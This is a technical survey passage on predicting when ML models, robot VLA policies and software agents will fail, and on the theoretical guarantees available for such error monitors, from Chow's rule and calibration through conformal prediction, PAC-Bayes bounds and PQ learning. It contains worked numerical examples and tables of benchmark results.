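To weigh misses against false alarms, engineers need an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong on a given input. They can get one from the model's own confidence, from disagreement among several models, or from a second model trained on the first one's errors. On single images, the model's own confidence has been very hard to beat. Robots and software agents, however, carry out long tasks that can go wrong at any step. Trained predictors work fairly well on robots, though often only late in the run. Early predictions for software agents have been little better than chance.

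### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs $d$. If the model's top answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when $1-p$ is greater than $d$, so the rule is

$$\text{abstain if } \max_k P(k \mid x) < 1-d$$

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns. It is equivalent to the earlier rule for rejecting inputs, with $d = 1/(1+c)$ when a miss is as bad as $c$ false alarms. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors while answering the same share of inputs.

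For example, a classifier labels 1,000 images, 200 at each of five confidence levels. If those confidences are accurate, it makes 2 errors at 99% confidence, 10 at 95%, 20 at 90%, 60 at 70% and 100 at 50%. Coverage is the share of images it answers.

| Cost of abstaining | Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% | 192 of 1,000 | 19.2% |
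| 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% | 92 of 800 | 11.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 60% | 32 of 600 | 5.3% |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 40% | 12 of 400 | 3.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 20% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve, which Jaeger and colleagues preferred as a measure, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. A more accurate model has a lower curve even if its monitor is no better. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, therefore subtract the area under the curve that a perfect ranking would give. In the example, a perfect ranking would put all 808 correct answers first, so no errors would appear until coverage passed 80.8%.

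### Calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Many networks are overconfident. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a ten-class image classifier that averaged 98.1% confidence on 1,000 images but got only 92.4% of them right. A calibrated classifier with that confidence would have made about 19 errors, but this one made 76. Chow's rule, which accepts an answer only when the model's confidence is high enough, would therefore accept too many of this classifier's answers.

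Engineers usually correct miscalibrated confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled examples. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) says that this improves calibration without changing how maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks the answers, but the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when there are two classes. Suppose one image has one class 1 logit behind the top class and the rest far behind, while another has nine classes each 3.5 logits behind. The second image has the higher confidence at $T = 1$ (79% against 73%) but the lower confidence at $T = 2$ (39% against 62%). Still, temperature scaling mainly corrects the level of confidence, and it isn't designed to pick out the errors that a model makes confidently.

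Temperature scaling needs labelled examples from the conditions in which the model will be used. A temperature $T$ fitted to clear photographs may leave the model overconfident on foggy ones.

### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and they may make the same mistakes. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-50 each mislabeled about 24% of ordinary images but disagreed on only 16%. Both copies therefore gave the same wrong label to at least 8% of the images, so a monitor that compared them would miss at least a third of either copy's errors.

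Monte Carlo dropout is a version that takes less computation. It runs one network many times, with random parts switched off each time, and compares or averages the results. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 runs per image. With an older kind of network, averaging mostly helped a little. On ordinary wildlife photographs, for instance, the average error rate among accepted answers fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. With a vision transformer on tissue images from a hospital absent from training, the rate rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. This measure also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so some of the increase may come from worse answers rather than worse ranking.

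When Jaeger and colleagues added house numbers to the test of an older network trained on CIFAR-10, a score based on disagreement alone left an average error rate of 45.3%, against 42.9% for plain MSP. If disagreement reflects what a model hasn't learned, it should have done especially well here, because house numbers were new classes to the network. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) also cautions that uncertainty estimates can become much worse when conditions change.

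### Training a mentor

Han and Zhang's mentor network predicts a classifier's errors from the image. One of its two outputs imitates the classifier's scores for every class, and the other gives the chance that the classifier's answer is right. The imitation seems to help, since the mentor's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.9% to 59.3% without it.

These figures are balanced accuracies, which average the share of errors that a monitor flags and the share of correct answers that it passes. Random guessing scores 50%, however rare errors are. On a mixture of ordinary, corrupted and attacked ImageNet photographs, the best mentor reached 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for MSP with a threshold of 0.7 and 66.7% for the best of the earlier trained predictors. The mentor's lead was wider on one type of attack, where it reached 73.1% and the best alternative reached 64.7%.

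That is an improvement, but a mentor with 70.4% accuracy still makes many mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 760 of 1,000 images right, and the mentor is 70.4% accurate on both the classifier's errors and its correct answers. The mentor flags 169 of the 240 errors but also flags 225 correct answers, so more than half of its flags are false.

Training a mentor requires labelled images on which the classifier fails, and the mentor's accuracy depends heavily on which images are used. On CIFAR-10, a mentor trained on images with the smallest adversarial changes reached 74.3% accuracy, while one trained on changes eight times as large reached 49.7%, no better than guessing. Han and Zhang suggest that slightly altered images lie close to the boundaries between the classifier's classes, and so provide more information about where those boundaries are.

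### More than four years of comparisons with plain confidence

Two studies from 2022 compared many scores for predicting mistakes on the same tests. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* found that no advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence across a wide range of medical images. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar result on a wider mix of images and showed how separate tests had hidden it. ConfidNet, an earlier method that trains a predictor of errors, ranked errors better than averaging dropout runs. But averaging dropout runs also made the classifier more accurate, so it left slightly fewer errors among the accepted answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

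Shin and Kim repeated the exercise in October 2026 with 19 existing scores and a new one, CANARY. They tested five ImageNet networks on corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and natural photographs chosen because they were hard. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors on three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
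| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore (agreement with nearby training examples) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |

Distances between features are poor predictors of a system's mistakes, and adding them to confidence may not help. In *ShiftGuard*, the combination was worse at detecting errors than confidence alone. Shin and Kim explain that such distances mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which maximum softmax probability (MSP) already measures.

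CANARY therefore removes the main directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary. It compares what is left of an image's features with the same remainder for training images of the predicted class, then combines the result with MSP. MSP gets 90% or more of the weight for most networks, and 70% for the weakest. The gains over MSP are very small but consistent, and are largest where MSP is weakest. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. It still doesn't flag a misclassified image that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

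### Robots that fail partway through a task

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot directly. It repeatedly receives camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and outputs the next few movements, until the task ends. A robot told to put a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot but miss the bowl.

A model's confidence is much less useful for predicting mistakes in robot control than on photographs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores based on the probabilities that one vision-language-action (VLA) model, OpenVLA, assigned to its actions. The scores had balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.53, where random guessing would give 0.5.

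Researchers can easily record whether a run succeeded, but marking the moment when it went wrong takes expert time. SAFE, a failure predictor from 2025, gets round this by labelling every step of a failed run as a failure, including the good grasp. Park, Li and colleagues look for the bad steps instead. Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, passes the VLA model's internal activations to a small network that outputs a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step $t$. The main training loss compares a failed run with a successful one:

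$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big)$$

With the margin $m$ at 1, a failed run that peaks at 0.7 and a successful run that peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training reduces the loss by raising the failed run's peak or lowering the successful run's, and nobody has to label the step at fault. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after that rise above the average before it. When the researchers labelled every step as a failure instead, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points.

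They compared Hide-and-Seek with SAFE and with OOD-style scores, which measure how far the activations are from those in successful runs. Each cell below gives the balanced accuracy for tasks in the monitor's training data, followed by a slash and the balanced accuracy for tasks left out. SAFE-MLP is the better overall of two versions of SAFE.

| Robot model and tasks | Success rate | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
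| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 51.0% | 0.670 / 0.513 | 0.758 / 0.639 | 0.823 / 0.775 | 0.852 / 0.834 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 84.2% | 0.788 / 0.634 | 0.580 / 0.623 | 0.870 / 0.801 | 0.885 / 0.892 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, VLABench (simulated) | 40.3% | 0.637 / 0.611 | 0.535 / 0.704 | 0.788 / 0.641 | 0.856 / 0.713 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, cubes (real arm) | 61.2% | 0.683 / 0.681 | 0.674 / 0.658 | 0.992 / 0.797 | 0.966 / 0.914 |
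| $\pi_{0.5}$, kitchen (real arm) | 63.7% | 0.779 / 0.630 | 0.693 / 0.644 | 0.784 / 0.878 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

The trained predictors do clearly better than the OOD-style scores on familiar tasks and mostly better on unseen ones. Averaged over the five rows, Hide-and-Seek falls from 0.905 on familiar tasks to 0.865 on unseen ones, SAFE-MLP from 0.851 to 0.778, and the Mahalanobis distance from 0.711 to 0.614. The nearest-neighbour score stays at about 0.65, and on unseen VLABench tasks it almost ties with Hide-and-Seek. So OOD-style scores don't always get much worse on unseen tasks, and some are mediocre on both kinds. Park, Li and colleagues also gave these scores examples of failed runs, which an ordinary OOD detector wouldn't have.

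Even the monitors with the best figures raise many false alarms when the robot usually succeeds. At a success rate of 84.2%, 158 of 1,000 runs fail. A monitor that correctly classifies 89.2% of failed runs and 89.2% of successful runs would catch 141 of the failures and interrupt 91 successful runs, so about 39% of its alarms would be false.

### Reading progress and predicting outcomes

A robot can also fail without behaving erratically, for instance by repeating a smooth movement that doesn't advance its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore combines two checks in a monitor called Sentinel. One detects inconsistency between successive planned actions, and the other uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress.

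Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, get an estimate of progress from the VLA model itself. They use only successful runs and label each moment with the share of the run still to come. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this share, $\hat{\zeta}_t$, from the internal activations. The monitor's score is the gap between the prediction and the normal schedule:

$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\right)$$

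where $\bar{T}$ is the average length of a successful run. If that is 100 steps, a robot at step 60 should have 40% of its task left. If the formula gives 70%, the score is 0.30.

The following AUROC scores measure how well failed runs were distinguished from successful ones in simulation, with three of six tasks left out of training each time.

| Monitor | Trained on failures? | All tasks in training | Unseen tasks |
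| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| logpZO (OOD-style, on activations) | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| RND-OE (OOD-style, on camera images) | No | 0.874 | 0.661 |

The progress probe transfers as well as SAFE-MLP, even though it was trained without any failures, so what a monitor measures may matter more than whether its training data include failures. Falling behind schedule is a bad sign in most tasks, whereas a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot is doing it well.

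Elapsed time probably accounts for some of this success. At step 150 of a task that normally takes 100, the schedule term alone adds 0.5 to the score, so a run that goes on long enough will set off the alarm whatever the activations contain. The timing results fit this explanation. With false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the probe had caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

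*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to raise an alarm before the robot moves. It first trains a detector to estimate the risk of failure from camera images. A second network takes the current image and the proposed movements, and predicts the detector's internal description of the scene after those movements. The detector then estimates the future risk from that description. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

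The next table gives balanced accuracies. The brackets show the average time of the first alarm as a fraction of the failed run, with a missed failure counted as 1. FIPER combines an OOD-style score for camera images with uncertainty about the next action.

| Robot model and tasks | Success rate | FIPER | SAFE-MLP | ReAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.6% | 0.808 (0.81) | 0.687 (0.64) | 0.770 (0.33) |
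| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 80.4% | 0.866 (0.52) | 0.869 (0.38) | 0.865 (0.40) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboTwin | 48.4% | 0.815 (0.49) | 0.668 (0.61) | 0.785 (0.31) |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 66.6% | 0.597 (0.59) | 0.559 (0.72) | 0.779 (0.59) |

FIPER is more accurate than ReAP in two of the four settings and equally accurate in a third, but its alarms generally come later. ReAP leads in all four settings on a measure that rewards both accuracy and earliness.

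The SAFE-MLP column shows that results for the same method may not be comparable across papers. On OpenVLA and LIBERO-10, Park, Li and colleagues measured 0.823 on familiar tasks and 0.775 on unseen ones, while Liu, Qing and colleagues measured 0.687. The two teams used different runs and alarm settings.

### Is the run going wrong, or is the task just hard?

Software agents, which use a language model to work through a job such as fixing a bug, also fail partway. Papers on predicting these failures often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that such figures may be very weak evidence that a predictor can tell whether a particular run is in trouble.

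They give the example of two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, succeeding nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. Suppose a predictor ignores what the agent does and gives every run on the easy bug a failure score of 0.1 and every run on the hard bug 0.9. There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, so AUROC is calculated from 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, a failure on the hard bug correctly scores higher than a success on the easy one, and in one pair the order is wrong. The other 18 pairs are ties between runs on the same bug, and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, but it is only 0.5 when calculated for either bug alone.

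With more tasks, same-task pairs almost disappear. If they make up a share $w$ of all pairs, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

and in the researchers' data $w$ was at most 0.00068. A monitor that went from guessing to perfection within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.00034 if nothing else changed.

Their largest test used about 80,000 runs by three Llama-3 models on programming tasks. They compared predictors that read the first few turns of a run against a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task.

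| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Task difficulty only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor that ignores the run scores by far the best on the usual measure. It could help a company decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which runs to stop.

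Other methods did no better early on. A monitor released by other researchers scored 0.49 to 0.52 within a task after one step, and attempts to predict failure from a model's internal activations averaged about 0.51. Leaked information about run length had also raised some earlier scores. A forecast made a quarter of the way through a run is timed using the run's final length, which isn't known at that point. One predictor scored 0.630 at such a checkpoint, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount to read.

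The same objection applies to the robot studies wherever they pool tasks with different success rates, but some of their evidence avoids it. Liu, Qing and colleagues replaced the proposed movements with ones from another run of the same task, which left the task's difficulty unchanged. The balanced accuracy of ReAP's outcome predictor fell from 0.764 to 0.665, so the predictor must have been using information about the particular run.

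A robot's failures may also be easier to detect because a dropped object is visible, while a coding agent can follow a wrong idea for a long time without an obvious error. But the comparison makes the robot monitors look better than they are, because their scores usually cover the whole run. The progress probe also caught few failures in the first half of a run.

### Beyond the predictor's own training conditions

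In their image experiments, Shin and Kim chose all of CANARY's settings using ordinary photographs, and it still worked under nearly every shift they tried. That is encouraging, but most of the ranking comes from maximum softmax probability (MSP), which they didn't train to predict errors.

The robot results show partial transfer to new tasks. The unseen tasks used the same robot and the same kind of work as the familiar ones, yet accuracy sometimes dropped sharply. SAFE-MLP, for example, fell from 0.992 to 0.797 on the cube tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested six tasks on a real arm, where the advantage of training on failures disappeared. On tasks left out of training, the OOD-style logpZO score beat SAFE-MLP in four of the six, including pouring coffee beans (0.75 against 0.31). The progress probe scored between 0.60 and 0.94. Each task had only 20 test runs. These figures also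 compare individual moments, and failed moments come late in a run, so elapsed time may again explain part of the scores.

In a study of software agents across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict within a task when the model was more capable. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. But engineers who tune a monitor on one model can't assume it will work as well on the next.

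Task difficulty carried over between models much better. Across 500 programming tasks, two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.86, so one model's record is a good guide to which tasks the other will fail.

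## What can be guaranteed about a monitor that predicts mistakes?

A failure predictor's test results hold for the conditions of the test, but engineers would like a guarantee that also covers other conditions. No monitor can reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs without assumptions about them, and a monitor that predicts mistakes instead also needs such assumptions.

### Two worlds with the same training data

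Take a model that labels a stretch of road "clear" or "blocked", and suppose engineers have no data from roads under fresh snow. In one possible world, the model's answer is correct for every snowy road. In another, the opposite answer is always correct, so the model is always wrong. The two worlds are the same everywhere else. Engineers in both worlds therefore have the same training data, train the same model and build the same monitor. If the monitor rejects a share $r$ of the snowy inputs, then

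$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{false-alarm rate, first world}} + \underbrace{(1-r)}_{\text{miss rate, second world}} = 1$$

A monitor that rejected answers at random, without using the image, would do equally well. More training data from dry roads wouldn't help, and neither would unlabelled pictures of snowy ones, because the pictures are the same in both worlds. Even if the monitor detected snow with certainty, that would not determine whether it should reject the model's answer.

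The two worlds need not be equally likely, and engineers may have good reasons to believe in one of them. Without such reasons, the best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, setting $r = 20/21$ minimises the loss in the worse of the two worlds, so the monitor should reject about 95% of snowy inputs, much as an OOD detector would.

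Any guarantee about both kinds of error needs either an assumption that rules out one of the worlds or data that distinguish them.

### Two impossibility results from 2026

*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for physical systems such as power grids. An operator has records from a period of safe operation of both the conditions, such as electricity demand, and the grid's response. For a new period, the operator knows only the conditions and wants to test whether the grid would exceed its limits in at most a share $\alpha$ of them.

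If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the new conditions lie outside the support of the old ones, the records are consistent with two different grids. One never exceeds its limits in the new period, and the other exceeds them in every condition outside the old support. The records are the same for both, so a test that raises a false alarm for the first grid with probability at most $\beta$ also raises a correct alarm for the second with probability at most $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 10%, the test fails to warn about the second grid at least 90% of the time.

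Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only the proportion of safe and unsafe cases changes. Their method trains a network to summarise each set of conditions in one or a few numbers, and they assume that the distribution of these summaries stays the same within each group. If the summary averages 0.2 for safe cases and 0.8 for unsafe ones, an average of 0.26 in the new period means 10% of the new cases are unsafe.

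They compared their test with two others, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate, for alarms about a whole batch of conditions.

| Simulated system | Test for any change in conditions | Test on predicted failures | *Learning to Test* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass on a spring | 1.00 / 0.47 | 0.17 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.00 |
| Pendulum | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.13 / 0.02 |
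| Power grid | 0.01 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.01 |

The grid result is the least informative because the researchers changed only the share of unsafe cases, which guarantees that their assumption holds. For the spring and the pendulum, they changed the conditions themselves, so the assumption held only approximately, but the test still worked well. An operator of a real grid can't check the assumption without observing some responses in the new period.

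The other result, in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, concerns the alarm threshold of an OOD detector that receives unlabelled inputs. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs used to score above the threshold, and now 14.5% of all inputs do. The familiar inputs may have drifted, or 5% of inputs may now be OOD and all score above the threshold (0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%). In the theorem's construction, the whole distribution of scores is the same in both cases.

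To keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, the detector can flag only 10 of every 14.5 inputs in the top range. In the second case it therefore catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the OOD inputs. For a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a share $\pi$ of OOD inputs, the ceiling is

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

This is much less severe than the snow example because the OOD inputs all have unusual scores, which at least narrows down which inputs could be OOD. The theorem is about unfamiliar inputs, but a rise in a failure predictor's scores would be ambiguous in the same way if nobody checked the model's answers.

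### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past cases. It assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition.

To limit misses to 5%, engineers could collect 99 inputs that the model got wrong and that played no part in training the monitor. They rank these by the monitor's score, where higher means more suspicious, and set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Now the model makes a new mistake. If all 100 mistakes are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The monitor misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. In general, a threshold at the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores gives

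$$\Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{the model is wrong}) \leq \frac{k}{n+1}$$

A 5% limit requires at least 19 known mistakes, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999. Engineers can limit false alarms the same way by ranking correct answers, which are easier to collect.

The guarantee holds for any monitor, including a useless one. If the scores were random numbers, the threshold would still catch 95% of mistakes, but it would also flag about 95% of correct answers. A single threshold can guarantee one of the two rates, and the other depends on how good the monitor is.

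The 5% limit is also an average over inputs, so someone driving in fog can't rely on it. If a tenth of the mistakes happen in fog and the rest in clear weather, a monitor that misses 41% of the mistakes in fog and 1% of those in clear weather still meets the limit.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, as Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) stress in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. In a simple simulated problem, conformal predictors met a 5% limit on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it because calibration sets vary by chance. With 99 independent mistakes in the calibration set, the threshold's true miss rate is above 5% whenever fewer than five of them come from the lowest-scoring 5% of all mistakes, which happens about 44% of the time. A manufacturer with one calibration set can't tell whether its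 threshold's true miss rate is above 5%, but setting a stricter threshold than the formula requires gives some protection.

Exchangeability rules out the snow problem, because if snowy roads are common in use, a large calibration set will include them except by bad luck. But exchangeability often fails in practice. *Self-Poisoning* measured what happened when engineers set an OOD detector's threshold on training data and inputs then drifted slightly. Over 96 combinations of data sets and networks, the false-alarm rate averaged 19.4% instead of the intended 10%. A correction that uses unlabelled inputs lowered the rate to 4.2% where drift mattered, but the corrected detector typically caught only about two thirds as many OOD inputs as one with an ideal threshold.

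### A guarantee for one particular monitor

Farid, Snyder and colleagues seek a guarantee that holds for the monitor an engineer actually has. They consider a robot that meets a series of environments, such as rooms with different obstacles, and assume these are drawn independently from one distribution, which they don't need to know. The monitor sees the robot's camera images and predicts whether the run will fail.

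Their method comes from PAC-Bayes theory, an extension of probably approximately correct learning to predictors chosen at random. Training begins with one distribution over a network's parameters and adjusts it to another, from which engineers draw the monitor. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training environments,

$$\text{average error} \;\leq\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

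where $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training moved the distribution. For 10,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the added margin is 2.2 percentage points if $D$ is 0 and 3.2 if it is 10.

They tested this on a small drone with a policy that crashed in about 25% of simulated obstacle courses. The theory guaranteed that the monitor would be wrong in at most 12.8% of courses, and in simulation it was wrong in 10.1%. In a harder setting with hidden obstacles, where the drone crashed about half the time, the bound was 15.4% and the measured error was 12.5%. Bounds this close to the measured error are unusual for neural networks, but these are still far too high for a passenger vehicle. They also limit only the average error across courses, so they don't guarantee that the monitor will be right on the next one.

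A monitor can also meet a bound on total error while still making the errors that matter most. In one example from the paper, the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure if at least 87.5% of runs succeed. The researchers therefore derived separate bounds for misses and false alarms. The tightness of these bounds depends mainly on how many examples the engineers have of the rarer outcome, usually failure.

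In 30 flights with a real drone, the monitor caught all 11 crashes that would have happened and raised three false alarms. This is weak evidence that it rarely misses a crash, because a monitor that missed 20% of crashes would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

### Learning from outcomes in the new conditions

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, let the robot act in the new environments and then count its failures. They first train a policy with a guaranteed upper bound on its average cost in the training distribution, which is again unknown. If the average cost over $n$ new environments exceeds the bound by $\tau$, the probability of a result at least that bad without a real decline is at most

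$$e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

For example, the team trained a robot arm to pick up mugs, with a bound of 10% on its failure rate. If the arm then dropped three bowls in a row, $\tau$ would be 0.9 and the formula would give less than 1%. The detector flagged bowls after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm, with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

This method can distinguish the two snowy worlds because it measures whether the robot succeeds. It also doesn't react to harmless novelty. In the drone tests, maximum softmax probability and Max-Logit detected harmful changes about as well, but they also reacted to changes that didn't affect the flight. However, this method needs some failures to happen first, which may be acceptable for a dropped bowl but isn't for a car, unless the penalty for failure also counts near misses. In the drone tests it did, because the penalty rose as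 the drone passed closer to an obstacle.

The alarm also concerns average performance in the new environments, so it can warn an operator to stop using the arm for bowls but can't predict which bowl the arm will drop.

### Rejecting inputs with the help of unlabelled data

In many applications, engineers can collect inputs from the new conditions but not the correct answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that these inputs can be enough to limit how often a system accepts an input and labels it wrongly. Their framework, PQ learning, allows the old and new sources of inputs to differ in any way, but assumes that the true labelling rule is the same for both and belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension $d$.

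Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. It searches the class for another rule that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest until no such rule remains.

The true rule is one of the candidates because it agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ still made many mistakes on accepted inputs, the search would find the true rule, or a candidate that disagrees with $h$ even more, and continue. The search therefore stops only when $h$ makes few mistakes on the inputs it still accepts.

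With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples, the theorem promises with probability at least $1-\delta$ that accepted mistakes make up at most $2\varepsilon$ of new inputs, and that the algorithm rejects at most $\varepsilon$ of old ones, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 examples of each kind, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.5% for a rule with $d = 2$, such as an interval. For $d = 1{,}000$ and a million examples of each kind, it is about 34%, so the limit on accepted mistakes is 68%. Large neural networks generally have much higher VC dimensions, so the bound is not useful for them.

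The guarantee doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because it doesn't cover false alarms on new inputs. If snowy roads made up a tenth of the new inputs and the class contained the true rules of both worlds, Rejectron would reject most of the snowy roads in either world. The share of new inputs it rejects is at most the share of old inputs it rejects plus the total variation distance between the two sources. If the sources don't overlap, that distance is 1, and Rejectron may reject every new input.

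Unlabelled data help against one kind of attack. An attacker who finds one misclassified image can send it thousands of times, and a monitor fixed in advance will accept every copy if it accepts the first. Rejectron can detect an unusual concentration of similar inputs and reject them. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack and a natural shift, in which a classifier trained on lower-case letters also received capitals. A simplified version of the method that ignores the training labels was accurate on the inputs it accepted, and most of those it rejected were repeated images or capitals.

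### Certifying a whole deployment

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) allows a coarser response, in which the algorithm receives the same data as in PQ learning and either rejects the new source entirely or outputs a classifier. If it outputs one, then with high probability the classifier's average error on the new source is at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm must accept with high probability if the new source is identical to the old one, but it may reject any other source, even if the difference is harmless.

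One of the tests applies when a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes and the training inputs follow a normal distribution. The training labels locate the boundary to within a small angle, so only inputs in a thin wedge around it are in doubt. The algorithm counts the unlabelled new inputs in that wedge. If 80 out of 10,000 fall there, at most 80 of the predicted labels can be wrong, wherever the other inputs lie. If thousands fall there, the algorithm rejects the source.

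The test is quick because it relies on the simple shape of the boundary and on a training distribution that engineers would have to verify. For other rules, such as decision trees, the algorithm compares averages of powers and products of the input values in the two sources. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach with algorithms that can accept moderate shifts. Earlier algorithms either needed intractable computations or could reject everything after a tiny shift. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, including networks with one hidden layer. However, a modern image classifier has dozens of layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of its inputs.

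Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found that rejecting whole sources is computationally no easier than rejecting single inputs if engineers assume nothing about the training distribution. An algorithm that rejects a source has detected a difference between the training inputs and the new ones. Engineers can apply it repeatedly to parts of the input space to find the regions that contain mostly new inputs, then reject only the inputs in those regions.

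The equivalence implies that an efficient algorithm for flat boundaries under every training distribution would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so such an algorithm is probably hard to find. The researchers avoid this difficulty by letting the algorithm request correct labels for inputs it chooses, before it receives data from the new source. Engineers do something similar when they choose test conditions, but an algorithm that can request labels for arbitrary combinations of pixels may produce images that no person can label.

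These results mostly assume that one rule in the class is correct in both sources. Otherwise the guarantee includes a term $\lambda$, the lowest sum of errors on the old and new sources that a single rule in the class can achieve. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightened the bound. For example, if the best rule is wrong 5% of the time and the source hasn't changed, $\lambda$ is 10%. The usual guarantee then allows an error of about 15%, and the new one allows about 10%.

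But $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers in the new source, and Stavropoulos notes that engineers generally can't estimate it without them. In the snow example, if the class contains the true rule of the first world but nothing close to that of the second, $\lambda$ is zero in the first world and positive in the second, even though the available data are the same in both. An algorithm can therefore accept a source and make many mistakes there without violating its guarantee.

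### How much testing would it take?

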